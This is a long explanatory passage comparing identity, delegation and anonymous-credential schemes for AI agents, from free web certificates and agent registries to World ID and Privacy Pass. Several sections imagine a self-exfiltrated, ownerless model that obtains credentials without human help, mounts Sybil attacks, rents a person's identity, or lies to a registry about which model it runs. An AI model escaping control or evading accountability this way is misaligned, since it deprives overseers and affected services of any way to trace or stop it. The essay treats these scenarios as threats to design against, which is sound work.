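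The few companies in control also have a lot of power. Google can change the rules for every authority at once. It plans to make Chrome reject authorities that use a certain common type of key from March 15, 2027, according to its *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*. Free issuance has also become concentrated. In April 2026, Let's Encrypt served 65.3% of the websites whose authority W3Techs (2026) could identify.

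### The same design for agents

The hobbyist already has most of what she would need for a free credential. Her agent can sign requests with a Web Bot Auth key, and when a shop fetches her key directory over HTTPS, her free web certificate shows that the directory comes from her domain. An issuer for agents could add a short-lived statement tying the key to the domain, a public log entry, and a way to cancel the statement if she lost the key. Her agent's software could request all this during installation.

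A developer can't use her web certificate to identify her agent. Let's Encrypt's certificates used to work for the client's side of a connection as well as the website's, but Google's rules for Chrome now require separate systems for the two uses. Let's Encrypt's *Ending TLS Client Authentication* (2025) set July 8, 2026 as the last day for client use. Agents would therefore need their own issuers, and someone would have to police those issuers. Cloudflare considers web certificates the closest precedent for this kind of accountability and says nothing equivalent exists for clients.

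Getting services to accept the credentials would be harder than issuing them, since the software for issuing them largely exists. A browser opens any site with a valid certificate, whether it belongs to a bank or a stamp collector. Services would likewise have to admit any agent with a valid credential until it gave them a reason not to.

A signature already lets a shop recognise a returning caller. With this credential, the shop could also contact the caller, provided that the issuer had checked the email address. The issuer could do that automatically by emailing a code. If a bug made the hobbyist's agent request the same page 10,000 times overnight, the shop could write to her or block only her domain. Today it might have to block her network address, which she may share with her neighbours.

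### Valid certificates on fraudulent sites

Free certificates were just as convenient for criminals. Naked Security's *Halfway there! Firefox users now visit over 50% of pages via HTTPS* warned that criminals ran encrypted sites too. In March 2017 The SSL Store, a company that sells certificates, counted 15,270 certificates from Let's Encrypt with "PayPal" in the domain name. It estimated from a sample that almost 97% of them belonged to *phishing* sites, which imitate a real company to steal passwords. The SSL Store was competing with a free product, but anyone could check its count against the public certificate logs.

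In 2023 Google removed the padlock symbol from Chrome's address bar. Nearly all phishing sites had one by then, and many people took it to mean that a site was trustworthy.

The certificates on these sites were genuine and correctly issued. They certified only that whoever set up a fake PayPal page controlled its domain, which was true. A free credential for agents, like a signature, would identify hobbyist.example without showing what its agent was there to do.

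Shops would get less out of the credential than browser users get out of certificates. Someone visiting her bank's website already knows the bank's name, so proof of the name protects her from impostors. A shop has no name in mind when an unfamiliar agent arrives. Proof that the agent belongs to hobbyist.example rules out someone impersonating the hobbyist, which nobody had much reason to do.

### When an ownerless model applies

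Let's Encrypt designed its process to run without human intervention, so a self-exfiltrated model with its own domain could pass the check without human help or deception, and renew its credential on time. As with signatures, a shop that admitted everyone with a free credential would admit the model too.

The model could also apply for several credentials under identities that look independent, which is called a *Sybil attack*. The computer scientist John Douceur showed in 2002 that, under realistic conditions, a system can't rule out this attack without a central authority to vouch for identities. Free credentials do have central issuers, but an issuer that checks only domains can't tell whether several domains belong to the same applicant.

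Suppose a new identity costs the attacker k, each service yields him a gain g before it blocks him, and he can use the identity at m services before word gets around. The attack pays if

mg > k.

A domain costs around $10 a year. If an attacker gains $5 per shop and 200 shops keep separate blocklists, he makes $1,000 from a $10 domain. If every shop learned of the first block immediately, he would make only $5, less than the domain cost him. Shared blocklists would help a great deal, but a mistake in one would affect every shop, as it would with a central allowlist.

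Issuers could screen applicants instead. Until January 2019, Let's Encrypt did a mild version of this, checking domains against Google's list of dangerous sites before issuing a certificate. But it had argued from the start that a certificate authority is badly placed to judge what a site does, since it sees only the application and the content can change the next day. Issuers of agent credentials would have the same problem, because an agent's owner can give it new instructions after it is approved.

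Stricter screening can fail too. For some software-signing certificates, the issuing authority must verify the company that applies. In April 2026 an attacker sent a malicious file through the support chat of DigiCert, a large certificate authority, obtained 27 of these certificates, and used them to sign malware. *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that an outside researcher found out before DigiCert did.

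Screening would still stop some attackers, and it might well stop an ownerless model that had no company or passport to show. But somebody would have to pay for the screening and decide who passes. The hobbyist would again have to fill in a form and hope a stranger approved it, which free credentials were meant to avoid.

### Earning a record

A compromise is to give everyone a credential but start new agents with low limits, which a service would raise over time for agents that behaved well.

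This works well for reading pages. Suppose a shop lets every new domain read 100 pages a day. The hobbyist checks 20 cameras each morning, so the limit never affects her. A scraper who wants a million pages a day would need 10,000 domains, which would cost about $100,000 a year. Some domains sell for $1 in their first year, which would reduce the cost to $10,000, but a scraper would probably notice even that expense.

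The shop has to decide, though, whether subdomains share a limit, because a domain's owner can create any number of them for free, such as a1.agents.example and a2.agents.example. If each subdomain had its own limit, a single $10 domain would be enough for the whole million pages. If all of a domain's subdomains shared one limit, so would the customers of a hosting company that gives each customer a subdomain.

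For more valuable actions, the attacker can register 1,000 domains, have each agent browse politely for six months, and then misuse them all in one afternoon. To make this unprofitable, a service should never let an agent do something that would earn the attacker more than he spent building its record. Six months of reading product pages costs little beyond the domain, so a bank that allowed a $2,000 transfer on the strength of such a record would let him take $2,000 after spending perhaps $20. Good conduct on low-value actions should therefore unlock only slightly more valuable ones.

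This is hard on honest newcomers who need to do something valuable straight away. In a 2001 paper on easily replaced pseudonyms, the economists Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick argued that the problem is unavoidable when people can abandon a name with a bad reputation and return under a new one. Everyone then has to treat strangers with suspicion, including the honest ones, and no other arrangement does much better. As remedies, they considered charging an entry fee or giving each person a single identity that nobody can replace.

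Records of past behaviour also favour agents with a lot of traffic, as small email servers found, and agents that run for months. Services could reduce this bias by setting the limits for new agents high enough to be useful. For example, a shop loses little by letting an unknown agent look at 100 cameras, but it would turn away most people shopping for a camera if it first required a month of good behaviour from their agents.

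Earned standing is least effective against an ownerless model that supports itself by honest work. Such a model will deliver on time, pay its bills and collect good reviews, so every service it deals with will have a sound reason to raise its limits. Ball, who would let lawful ownerless agents trade, might regard this as success. Anyone who wants to stop such models from spreading would object that the system helps them grow.

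### Identifiers without an issuer

Some researchers would let agents register themselves, usually with a *decentralised identifier*. This is a name that its owner creates and links to a public key on a blockchain, which is a public record kept jointly by many computers. No company can refuse the registration. In *AgentDID*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such a system and registered 100 identifiers on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. Each registration took about 15 seconds and would have cost $0.88 on the real blockchain.

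Every agent in the system has two key pairs. The agent signs its everyday messages with one, and the person or firm that set it up keeps the other for changing the registration. Someone who stole the agent's everyday key could impersonate it for a while but couldn't take over its identifier.

An identifier alone shows only that the same key holder has come back. To prove anything more, the agent needs credentials from an issuer. In AgentDID, an issuer confirms who controls the agent, tries out its tools, and records how well it does on standard tests. The issuer also asks for a sample of text and looks for a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern, to confirm which model the agent runs. The hobbyist's agent could fail this check because her open-weight model may not produce a watermark. Someone could also cheat the check by forwarding the request to a different model.

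When the agent presents its credentials, the other party checks whether their issuers are on its list of trusted issuers. AgentDID therefore still relies on an allowlist, but of issuers instead of agents. If the hobbyist can't find a listed issuer that will give her credentials, she will have an identifier that nobody can take away but that few services will accept.

AgentDID also tests whether an agent is working properly at that moment, for example by having it summarise a text and report the date. In the experiments, the full exchange took about 13.5 seconds, nearly half of it for the identity check. Two agents about to work together for an hour could accept that delay, but a shop can't make an agent wait that long for a product page.

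The security analysis covers agents that impersonate others or misreport their own condition, but not one person registering a thousand agents. At $0.88 each, those agents would cost $880, while a thousand domains would cost about $10,000, so self-registration makes Sybil attacks cheaper.

### Many agents, short lives

Web certificates also suit websites because sites keep the same domain for years. After a decade of growth, Let's Encrypt protects close to a billion sites. Agents are far more numerous and may last only minutes. Xu and colleagues cite CrewAI, an agent platform company that reports more than 60 billion agent runs in total. If each run had needed its own certificate, Let's Encrypt would have taken over 16 years to issue them at ten million a day.

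Let's Encrypt also limits each registered domain to 50 certificates per week, according to selfhosting.sh's *Let's Encrypt Explained for Self-Hosting*. An operator that launched 1,000 agents a day would reach the weekly limit in a little over an hour.

New technology could make credentials much cheaper to issue. Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt works toward post-quantum certificates at web scale* (2026) describes Let's Encrypt's plan to offer certificates in 2027 that an authority signs in batches, with one signature per batch and the public log built in. But a log with an entry for every agent would also make public when the hobbyist ran hers.

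Making credentials cheaper to issue doesn't help an agent build a record, either. An agent that exists for ten minutes will be gone before any service has a reason to trust it. The credential and the record would have to belong to the operator, who could use them for each new agent. All of a firm's agents would then share one reputation, which has the same drawback as a shared signing key.

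## Tying an agent to an accountable person or firm

A developer's attestation shows who built an agent. A hobbyist can't get one because the laboratory that trained her model doesn't know what she does with it. But a shop could instead ask who is responsible for the agent, which is the hobbyist, since she set it to work. She has a name and an address, and a court could order her to pay for damage the agent causes, whichever model it runs.

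A self-exfiltrated model has no person or firm to answer for it. To pass, it would need someone to vouch for it or would have to use someone else's identity. Asking who answers for an agent therefore separates the ownerless model from the hobbyist, which request signing and free web certificates can't do because both can use them.

How much a service gains from knowing the answer depends on what it can do about the harm. If an agent causes damage H, the service can expect to recover

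t × min(H, W) − L,

where t is the chance of finding the principal and winning the case, W is what the principal can afford to pay, and L is the cost of trying. Suppose t is 50% and L is $300. A shop would lose money by suing over a fraudulent $60 order, while a bank that sued over a $2,000 transfer could expect to come out $700 ahead. For small harms, a shop has to rely on banning the person, which works only if she can't return under a new name.

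### From agent IDs to delegated authority

In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed giving an ID to each *instance* of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. The model's name isn't enough because two instances of the same model can behave very differently when their users give them different instructions. The ID would be a unique string linked to facts such as the instance's past incidents and any other agents it had created. Chan and colleagues thought the ID should name the user only when the stakes were high, for example when a company connects an AI system to critical infrastructure.

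Chan and colleagues describe a scenario that shows how an investigation would work. A user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates several more agents, run by different companies, to share the work. The telephone service records the ID of each agent that calls. When victims complain, the police go to the companies that ran those agents, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might find the user anyway by tracing network addresses, so in this case the IDs might only save time.

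The scheme relied on the company running the agent to create the ID. For people who run their own agents, Chan and colleagues suggested an automatic service like Let's Encrypt. They warned that without one, these users could be locked out or forced to use a company's agent.

Later work focused more on the person behind the agent. To tie an agent to a person, someone has to check who the person is, and someone has to link that identity to the agent or its actions. The link can stay private, just as a car's number plate doesn't show other drivers the owner's name.

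*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a person to give an agent limited authority and leave a record of doing so. The design extends OAuth, the standard that lets people connect an app to an online account without giving the app their password. There is still no common standard for agents. W3C's *Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group* formed because there was no agreed way to check who controls an agent, or what it may do, before dealing with it.

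### One purchase, from permission to dispute

Suppose a customer wants her agent to buy a camera by the weekend. She has already shown her passport to a registry, which linked her identity to a private key on her phone. She now approves this permission:

```
agent's key:   7f3a...c2
may do:        buy one camera
where:         shop.example
up to:         $900
until:         December 6, 2026, 18:00 UTC
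registered at: registry.example, number 5521-K
```

Call this permission D. Her phone signs it with her private key, which gives σ₁ = Sign(sk₁, D). The agent finds a camera for $850, writes an order O, and signs that with its own key, which gives σ₂ = Sign(sk₂, O). It sends all four to the shop, whose software makes these checks:

1. The registry confirms that the customer's public key belongs to number 5521-K, and the key verifies σ₁.
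2. The agent's key, as written in the permission, verifies σ₂. A thief who had only copied the permission would fail here.
3. The order is for one camera at this shop, and $850 is within the limit.
4. The permission hasn't expired, and the customer hasn't cancelled it.

Three weeks later, the customer says she never ordered a camera. The shop hands its records to an investigator, who asks the registry to identify number 5521-K. The registry names the customer, and her signature shows that someone with access to her phone approved the purchase. If the agent had ordered two cameras, the same records would show that the shop should have refused.

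The records would be less useful if she had told the agent not to buy a refurbished camera and it had bought one anyway. The permission didn't include that instruction, so the order would have looked valid to the shop, and her complaint would be with whoever supplied the agent. She could have put every instruction into the permission, but then the shop would have learned a lot about her.

Agents can also pass parts of a job to other agents. Each new permission then has to be narrower than the one it came from, but that alone doesn't limit total spending. If the customer's agent could spend a total of $900 at any shops, and it sent three helpers to three shops with a $900 limit each, they could spend $2,700 without any shop seeing a problem. The agent has to divide the $900 among them, or someone has to keep a running total, as a card company does.

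A valid permission also doesn't show what the customer intends to do. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) warns that knowing who is asking for access doesn't settle whether to grant it.

### Pseudonyms from a registry

The shop in this example didn't need the customer's name until she disputed the charge. Hadfield and colleagues describe a design from their August 2026 workshop that would make this standard. A principal registers an agent with an independent registry, which assigns the agent a *pairwise pseudonymous identifier* (PPID). Like a number plate, the identifier means little by itself, but the registry can trace it to a person or firm.

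"Pairwise" means that each service sees a different identifier. Login systems that already do this often compute it with a formula like

p = F(k, u, s),

where u is the user, s is the service, k is a secret that only the registry knows, and F is a function whose output looks random. The camera shop would always see the customer as 5521-K, while her bank saw some other number. The two couldn't use these numbers to work out that they were dealing with the same person.

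But the shops also couldn't share a blocklist. If the camera shop bans 5521-K, the next shop can't recognise her. The registry could cancel her registration everywhere, but then it would have to decide whether a complaint from one shop justifies shutting her out of all of them.

Services would choose how much to check. A shop could show a product page without checking identity, confirm that a PPID exists before taking an order, and ask for parts of the agent's profile before a large sale. A neutral third party would hold the sensitive records and release them only through due process, if the agent had caused harm. The registry would also have to track agents that copy themselves or merge, with lifespans from 20 milliseconds to 20 years.

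Hadfield and colleagues think companies could start without a new law or government body, because most of the technical parts already exist. The hobbyist could register herself as the principal, and nobody would need to approve her model.

### Trusted Agent Delegation

Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID identity system, proposed *Trusted Agent Delegation* on November 5, 2026, in Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026). The proposal responds to the problem of platforms that send many users' requests under one signature. According to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), its general rule is that websites and users should keep the same relationship and security duties when an agent comes between them.

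A website would choose how much it needs to know about the user from four levels, which Biometric Update describes:

- **Nothing.** The website can judge only the agent. This would be enough for looking at cameras.
- **Session.** The website can tell which requests belong to the same run of an agent, so it can stop one that misbehaves without affecting other users.
- **Account.** The agent's operator or a third party supplies an identifier that stays the same between visits. A shop could use it to recognise a regular customer.
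- **Unique.** A third party supplies an identifier that a person keeps everywhere, based for example on a government ID or a World ID. A shop with 500 limited-edition cameras could use it to sell one to each person.

Under the duty Biometric Update describes, operators would have to act against users whom websites report, much as email providers act on reports of spam. But a shop defrauded by such a user could still be left with the loss. Many customers expect more of operators. In a survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, a fraud prevention company, 65% said they would hold the company behind an agent responsible for fraud.

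Cloudflare already offers its customers one tool of this kind, the *Hashed User ID*. A hash turns an account name into a consistent string that doesn't display the name. If someone uses an agent to abuse an account on a website, the website can block that ID without blocking the agent's other users. The tool works on accounts, so it does little about agents that browse without logging in.

The account level depends on the operator's honesty. OpenAI has good reasons not to invent users, but a dishonest operator could make up a thousand and name a different one to ban after each complaint. A hobbyist who is her own operator would need a third party to supply her identifier, because one she issued herself would prove nothing. Her agent also isn't the proposal's main subject. Rijo says the proposal is limited to agents hosted somewhere other than the user's device, and local agents are only treated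 separately.

An ownerless model could pass the first three levels if an operator gave it an account, and only the unique level requires a human.

### AgentKit and World ID

World, the project that Tools for Humanity develops, already offers software for that level. To get a full World ID, a person looks into a device called an Orb, which photographs her irises and checks that she hasn't enrolled before. With *AgentKit*, she can then link her World ID to an agent's key. A shop that the agent visits can check that a real, unique person stands behind it. It can also see when several agents belong to the same person, so someone who runs a thousand agents gets one person's allowance. (AgentKit also works with a payment system for agents.)

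AgentKit lets a shop ban a person, but enrolment doesn't require a name, so neither the shop nor a court can simply look up whom to sue. A ban may be enough for a camera shop, which would rarely go to court over an order. AgentKit is a poor fit for a bank, which needs someone to cover a $2,000 loss.

### A company run by agents

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose placing the responsibility on a new kind of company, the *A-corp* (short for "algorithmic corporation"). It would have human owners but AI managers, and it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

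The paper proposes tying agents to a company because agents are hard to count. In its opening example, a man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models, and together they end up using a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody recognises the one that approved the connection.

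In an A-corp, investigators could trace the keys instead. The owner would give a master key to an AI manager, which would issue limited tokens to other agents. One agent might only be able to read network settings, while another could spend up to $100. Whatever an agent did with a valid token would legally be the company's own act, even if the company said the agent had exceeded its authority. A public registry would list the company's keys and what each one allowed, so a shop's software could check an order almost instantly.

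Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to register voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car can't check its registration beforehand, and a money launderer's customers wouldn't want to. Arbel and colleagues propose that the law eventually require agents to register before taking economically significant actions, and require businesses to check that they have. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused.

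This would make default deny a legal duty for the camera shop, at least when an agent places an order. The shop would also have to recognize that a customer was an agent, which is often hard when agents use ordinary browsers. It could be liable for an order it reasonably thought came from a person. Arbel and colleagues also suggest a lighter version that covers only high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, which would exempt most shops.

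Their account of the owner's privacy isn't quite consistent. They compare an order to a card payment, where the merchant doesn't learn the cardholder's identity unless a legal process requires it. But they also want ownership to be public, with changes recorded as they are for land. If anyone can search those records, a shop can look up the hobbyist's name from the company number on her order.

The owner would also have limited liability. Suppose someone puts $1,000 into an A-corp and its agents cause $50,000 of damage. The victims would share whatever the company had, and the owner would lose only her stake unless a court made her pay the rest. Courts sometimes do this when an owner used a company for fraud or gave it far too little money. Arbel and colleagues defend the limit partly because punishing an owner for something she couldn't have prevented deters nobody. That is reasonable for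 the man with slow internet, but Ball has met people who intend to release self-sustaining agents, and limited liability might let them do so while risking only the money they put into a small company.

Lawmakers are already considering similar companies. Hadfield and colleagues report that President Javier Milei has put a version before Argentina's Congress, and that Delaware introduced a proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" in July 2026. They are less sure that such companies are necessary, because existing law can already hold people responsible for their agents, and owners might use the companies to avoid liability.

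A self-exfiltrated model would have no A-corp unless a person set one up for it. Arbel and colleagues call such a copy "unbanked" and expect it to struggle to buy computing power, because sellers would prefer customers they can sue. This makes sense for a cloud provider that bills at the end of the month, but one that takes cryptocurrency in advance has much less reason to care whether it can sue a customer.

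### Registering agents that have no principal

Ball's persistent identifiers would bring self-sustaining agents into the system. In Hyperdimensional, he compares such an identifier to a US Social Security number, which a person keeps for life. Some identifiers would lead to a human user, and others would show that the agent had none.

It is hard to decide what the number should belong to. If it belongs to one running copy, a blacklisted agent can copy itself and register the copy as a newcomer. Ball also considers tying it to the model, so that a crime by one self-sustaining agent would count against every other self-sustaining agent built on the same model. He suggests this would give the AI systems that increasingly do AI companies' research a reason to make their successors behave well. He says the threshold would need to be much higher than one crime. But the registry would have to know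 which model each agent was running. An agent on its own rented servers could lie about this, and would have a good reason to if its model was close to the threshold.

A shop that deals with a registered ownerless agent gets a registration number it can ban and perhaps some assets a court can freeze. This isn't always worse than having a human to blame, because an ownerless agent with $5,000 in an account that a court can reach may be better able to pay for damage than an A-corp with $100.

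| Proposal | Who issues the identity | What the service learns | Who can name the principal | An agent with no principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPIDs | Independent registry | A number specific to that service, plus any profile details it asks for | The registry or escrow holder, after due process | Can't register |
| Trusted Agent Delegation | Operator or third party, depending on the level | Between nothing and a lasting personal identifier | Whoever issued the identifier, if they know the name | Can't reach the "unique" level |
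| AgentKit | World | That one unique person stands behind the agent | Nobody, from the World ID alone | Can't enrol |
| A-corp | Government registry | The company and what its agent may do | A court, or anyone if ownership records are public | Can't register without a human owner |
| Ball's register | A trusted body that doesn't exist yet | The agent's number and whether a human stands behind it | Not settled | Gets its own identifier |

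### Surveillance

An identity system that can be used to identify the person behind a harmful agent can also be used to identify the person behind a harmless one. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, lists people who might not want to be found, such as someone with a medical condition or someone job hunting without her current employer's knowledge. An agent's requests can reveal more than ordinary browsing does. A list of the airline websites someone visited shows that she wants to travel, but her instructions to an agent might also show that she needs a flight that suits her illness and gets her to an interview.

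Hiding a user's name protects her only partly. Chan and colleagues point out that the times and details of an agent's activity can identify its user. A government could also force the company running the agent to reveal who she is. SpruceID, which sells digital identity software, warns that a platform holding records that link users to their agents and each agent's actions would be an attractive target for such demands.

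Hadfield and colleagues would keep the records in escrow until a court asks for them. How well this protects people depends on the courts. Since July 2025, China has offered its citizens an official online number that they can use on websites instead of their names. The websites learn less about their users, but the authorities can still connect each number to a person. A PPID registry under that government's control would work much the same way.

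Democracies have had trouble with identity records too. In 2007, South Korea began requiring large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. Hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from two popular Korean services in 2011, and the country's Constitutional Court struck down the law the following year.

It would be safer to split the record linking a number to a name among several organisations in different countries, so that none could reveal the name alone. But investigations would take longer, and the fraudster might be gone before the organisations all agreed.

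Another reply is to ask for identity less often. Ball wants people to be able to speak anonymously online, but not to rent large amounts of computing power or order synthetic DNA anonymously. Chan and colleagues would still let agents without IDs use services. Flanagan adds that an agent can prove it has permission to do something without revealing who gave it. A shop that follows this advice would let anyone browse its cameras, and it would ask an agent to identify its principal only when something valuable is at stake.

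### Iris scans and missing documents

World's alternative to a passport has also met resistance. Kenya suspended World's enrolment in 2023, and Spain ordered it to stop collecting data in 2024. In January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority barred it from paying people for iris scans, because people who need money may not consent freely. People also can't replace their irises as they would a leaked password. World says it doesn't keep the photographs, but users have to trust the company and its auditors on that.

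World ID also covers few people. Biometric Update reports that it has more than 40 million users, nearly 20 million of whom have verified themselves in person. Those verified users are roughly one in 400 people worldwide, so a shop that accepted only World ID would turn away almost everyone.

Passports and national identity cards cover far more people but still leave many out. The World Bank estimates that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity. World can reasonably claim that its system would serve some of them better, since an iris scan needs no documents. A service that wants to exclude as few people as possible should therefore accept several kinds of proof, even though each added issuer is another one an attacker could fool.

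Some people, such as a woman hiding from a violent former partner, have documents but good reasons not to show them. For her, being able to do everyday things without any issuer matters more than how many issuers there are.

### Renting a person

An ownerless model could pay someone to vouch for it, or to rent a server in their own name and hand it over. Chan and colleagues compare passing on goods in this way to buying alcohol for a minor, and think it would be hard to track or prevent. They think people may hesitate to lend the ID itself, because a borrower could do lasting damage to its reputation.

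How well this works depends on what the lender has to lose. Someone who shops and banks online every day might want thousands of dollars to risk a permanent ban, but an attacker can look for someone who never plans to use the identity and might accept almost nothing. In 2023, sellers in China reportedly offered World IDs for as little as $30. The company behind World ID found that some people had been paid to enrol in person and the credential had gone to someone else's phone.

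At that price, a rented identity is only moderately harder to get than a $10 domain. An attacker who can gain $5 per shop makes a large profit across 200 shops if they keep separate blocklists, but loses $25 if they share a ban immediately. Pairwise identifiers protect honest users from tracking, but they also prevent shops from sharing bans directly, which makes a rented identity more valuable. A registry that could cancel an identity everywhere would reduce this problem, but it would also give the registry more power.

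An agent that earns about $200 a week, as one of Qu and colleagues' examples did, could afford $30 to rent an identity, but that would be a noticeable expense for an agent that barely covers its costs. World can also ask for a new face scan to check that the person using an ID is the one who enrolled. This makes renting harder, but an agent that needs its owner to complete a scan can't do much while she is asleep.

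If the law holds lenders responsible, investigators have someone to question. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, kept laptops at her home so that North Korean IT workers could pretend to be in the United States. The scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans and deceived more than 300 companies between 2020 and 2023. A court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in 2025, but the workers were out of its reach. A person who vouches for an ownerless model might similarly be easy to punish but unable to stop the model. Arresting that person would still let the registry cancel the identity, and it might lead other lenders to charge more than $30.

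### What the proposers would gain

Cloudflare would benefit from wide use of these identities. It decides which agents get its "Verified" status, and Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* notes that Cloudflare also provides the infrastructure on which many agents run. In August 2026 it announced a naming service, described in Verdict's *Cloudflare launches identity and payment tools for AI agent activity*, in which an agent might identify itself as research.example.cloudflare.pay. The service is optional for both sides, but businesses can reject agents that don't identify themselves, and each business that does so gives the hobbyist another reason to open a Cloudflare account.

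Tools for Humanity would gain users if websites began asking for proof of a unique person. One of its founders, Sam Altman, also runs OpenAI, whose agents are among those that websites are trying to identify. The proposal still addresses a real problem, because a shop has trouble banning one abusive user of a shared agent.

The two companies have invited others to join a coalition and plan to take specific problems to the IETF, where competitors can object. Rijo notes that the coalition launched without naming its members, so it was hard to tell whether any of them represented small developers.

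The hobbyist has the most to gain from a choice of issuers, including some that don't sell bot protection or agents. Her bank already knows who she is and could vouch for her. In the European Union, each member state has until the end of 2026 to offer residents a free digital identity wallet, which could serve the same purpose if shops agreed to accept it. If shops accept only World ID and Cloudflare's names, she will still depend on two companies to let her agent in, even after proving that she answers for it.

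## Anonymous proof of good conduct

To stop an agent from loading 5,000 pages, a shop only needs to know that the agent still has some of its allowance left and can't get a new one by returning under another name. It doesn't need to know who is responsible for the agent. Cryptographers know how to prove that an allowance isn't used up without revealing whose it is, but stopping someone from collecting a thousand allowances is harder.

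### The rate-limit trilemma

In April 2026 Cloudflare argued that a system for controlling access can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but only two of these at once. In a decentralised system no single party decides who can take part, and in an accountable one, visitors who misbehave pay for it later. Cloudflare calls this the *rate-limit trilemma* and gives an example of each pair:

- **Decentralised and anonymous.** The ordinary web works this way. A blocked visitor can open a new account and start again with a clean record.
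- **Decentralised and accountable.** "Log in with" buttons let a site recognise a returning visitor, but she has to register, and a third party learns which sites she uses.
- **Anonymous and accountable.** This probably needs someone to set rules and enforce them, as browser makers do for web certificates.

The examples fit loosely. A handful of large companies run most login buttons, so the buttons are not very decentralised. A certificate names the website's domain, so only the site's owner can stay anonymous.

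Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, may be a better example of the third pair. An Apple device gets a limited batch of one-time tokens that websites can't use to link its visits, but Apple decides which devices qualify. Even these tokens are only weakly accountable, because a website can't revoke the rest of the batch when a visitor misbehaves.

Cloudflare doesn't prove that the three properties are incompatible, and it is trying to build a system that has all three. The trilemma reflects a real obstacle, the Sybil attack. Preventing it requires tying each identity to something scarce, but that doesn't have to come from one company. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) suggests phone numbers, paid subscriptions and long-standing accounts, which thousands of organisations could check.

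"Accountable" also means less here than it does for a registry that can name an agent's principal, because the penalty falls on a credential and nobody can find out whom to sue.

### How Privacy Pass works

The oldest working system of this kind is *Privacy Pass*. Mozilla dates it to 2018, when it spared Tor users some of Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how it could limit the customers of an AI platform:

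1. A customer logs in to the platform, which acts as the *attester*. It checks that she hasn't already had her 100 tokens for this hour.
2. Her software picks a long random number k, disguises it, and sends the disguised version to an *issuer*.
3. The issuer signs the disguised number and returns it.
4. Her software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature σ on k. The pair (k, σ) is a token.
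5. Her agent sends the token to the camera shop with its request. The shop checks the signature and makes sure that it has never seen k before.

The disguise is called *blinding*. It works like an envelope lined with carbon paper. Someone who signs the outside also signs the slip of paper inside, without reading it.

An example with small numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose the issuer's public key is the pair N = 33 and e = 3, and its private key is d = 7. To sign a number, the issuer raises it to the 7th power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it and again taking the remainder after dividing by 33. The result should be the original number.

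The agent needs a signature on 5. It picks a secret number, r = 2, and computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. The issuer receives 7, signs it, and returns 28. The agent divides 28 by 2 and gets 14. The shop cubes 14 and gets 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33, so 14 is a valid signature on 5.

The issuer saw 7 and 28, while the shop saw 5 and 14. They couldn't link these pairs by comparing records, because the 7 could equally have come from another customer who wanted a signature on 10 and had picked r = 16. In practice N has 617 digits and the software adds some safeguards, but the signed number is hidden from the issuer just as completely. *Late binding with PQ privacy* (Patton, 2026) points out that even a quantum computer couldn't match a token to its issuance, although it could forge new tokens.

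Cloudflare handles billions of these tokens a day, mainly for services that hide people's network addresses. The tokens suit agents less well. Each token needs its own signature, so 1,000 requests require about 500 kilobytes of extra messages. An agent also can't safely use the same token at two shops, because the shops could link the visits. And if an agent with 100 tokens starts guessing passwords on its second request, it can still use the other 98.

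### One credential, many uses

Two newer designs try to fix these problems. With *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (ARC), an agent contacts the issuer once to get a credential, which it can then present up to N times at each service. An agent comparing prices at 200 shops could use one credential at all of them at once, and the shops couldn't tell that it was the same agent.

*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (ACT) add a balance. Suppose the hobbyist's agent starts with 100 credits at the camera shop. With each request, it sends a *zero-knowledge proof* that it has enough credits left. The proof reveals nothing else. The shop then issues a replacement credential with a lower balance. It might deduct one credit for a product page and 30 for a failed login, but it never sees the balance itself. If the shop is confident that a request was an attack, it can refuse to issue a replacement, which leaves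 the agent without any credits.

To show that a hidden balance isn't negative, the agent proves that it can write the balance in binary, with every hidden digit either 0 or 1. A balance of 12, for example, is 8 + 4 + 0 + 0. A larger maximum balance needs more digits and therefore a longer proof.

The table shows Cloudflare's measurements of these schemes' overhead for a client that needs 1,000 uses. It includes two kinds of Privacy Pass token, Blind RSA (used in the example above) and VOPRF. VOPRF tokens are faster, but only someone with the issuer's private key can check them.

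| Scheme | Server time to issue 1,000 uses | Server time to check one use | Data sent per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind RSA | 2,690 ms | 0.04 ms | 300 bytes |
| VOPRF | 99 ms | 0.06 ms | 96 bytes |
| ARC | 1.3 ms | 0.74 ms | 288 bytes |
| ACT | 0.25 ms | 1.8 ms | 1,867 bytes |

(The Blind RSA issuing time is the time for one token multiplied by 1,000.) The new credentials take very little computation to issue but more each time an agent uses them. For 1,000 uses, ACT takes about 1.8 seconds of server time and VOPRF about 0.16. A shop could probably spare two milliseconds per page, so speed is not the main obstacle.

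A bigger limitation is that a service needs the issuer's private key to check either kind of credential. Credentials from Cloudflare would therefore work only on websites behind Cloudflare. Versions that anyone can check are possible but less efficient.

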